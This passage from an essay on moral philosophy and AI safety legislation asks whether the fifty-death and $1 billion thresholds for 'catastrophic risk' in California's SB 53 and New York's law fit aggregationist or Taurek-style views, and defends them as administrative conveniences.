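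None of these rules ties a penalty to a number of people. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states base the fine on the severity of the violation, so a court could perhaps consider how many people the silence endangered, but once the fine reaches the limit, a larger number can't raise it. If a developer illegally failed to report a danger to eight billion people, a $1 million fine would come to about an eightieth of a cent per person, though other laws might make the developer pay far more.

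### Which view would draw these lines?

The rules that apply even when only one person is in danger are the easiest to justify. A numbers sceptic can accept all of them, because each responds to what one person stands to lose, without requiring anyone to add that loss to other people's. People who do add up losses can accept them too, since saving even one life matters far more than the effort of calling the police.

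The fifty-person threshold is harder to match to a moral view. The disclosure duties begin at fifty-one people and are the same at eight billion, which doesn't fit the view that every loss should be added up. Both legislatures seem to take that view in their statements of purpose, which say that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Pairwise comparison doesn't explain the threshold either, because the fifty-first person has no stronger claim than the fiftieth.

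The definition gives stranger results when it counts money. If a runaway model stole two dollars from each of 600 million people in one attack, the $1.2 billion theft would legally be a catastrophe, although nobody lost more than two dollars. Limited aggregation was meant to stop losses like these from being ranked with fifty-one deaths. The law also doesn't add deaths and property losses together, so an incident that killed exactly fifty people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would not meet either threshold. Someone who adds up every loss would find this absurd. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage, so such losses to a developer's investors can't make an incident a catastrophe.

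This definition does not follow from any view in the philosophical debate. The legislators presumably wanted one that was easy to apply, and that may be enough to justify it.

### A line drawn for convenience

Assessments cost money and officials can read only so many reports, so a disclosure law needs a threshold, and a round number is easy to check. Alexander's objection to deontologists, that their thresholds are arbitrary, has little force against a statute. Voting ages are arbitrary too, since people don't acquire political judgment overnight when they turn eighteen. Anyone who gives special moral importance to the fifty-first life has to explain why, but a legislature only has to choose a reasonable threshold, and it can lower that threshold from 100 to 50 without admitting a moral error.

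This explains why there is a threshold, but not why it depends on the number of people. An arbitrary rule, such as reading only the reports that arrive on Mondays, would be just as convenient for officials. Anyone who defends the threshold of fifty must also explain why officials should attend to bigger dangers first.

Taurek's island example gives a reason to put larger groups first without adding up losses. The Coast Guard captain may have to save the larger group because the islanders, who share the ship, would all have agreed to that rule in advance. A state emergency office belongs to the public in the same way. If Californians don't know which AI accident might strike them, each is safer when the office looks first at accidents that could strike many people. So a follower of Taurek could vote for SB 53. The argument is weaker for people who know in advance that they will always be in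 the smaller group, such as thirty patients with a rare disease who depend on the same AI-controlled implant. They would want a lower threshold or a separate rule for medical devices.

Convenience can therefore justify the threshold, whether or not losses add up, as long as the threshold only allocates paperwork and official attention. SB 53 mostly uses its threshold this way, because its duties are in addition to those in other laws. A developer whose system is about to kill forty people can't cite the threshold of fifty as permission to keep quiet, just as the man with the bad brakes couldn't excuse himself by saying that he had endangered only one neighbour. If a legislature did make fifty the point at which anybody had to be warned, the work of processing reports would be a poor reason for not warning the forty, since a telephone call would be enough.
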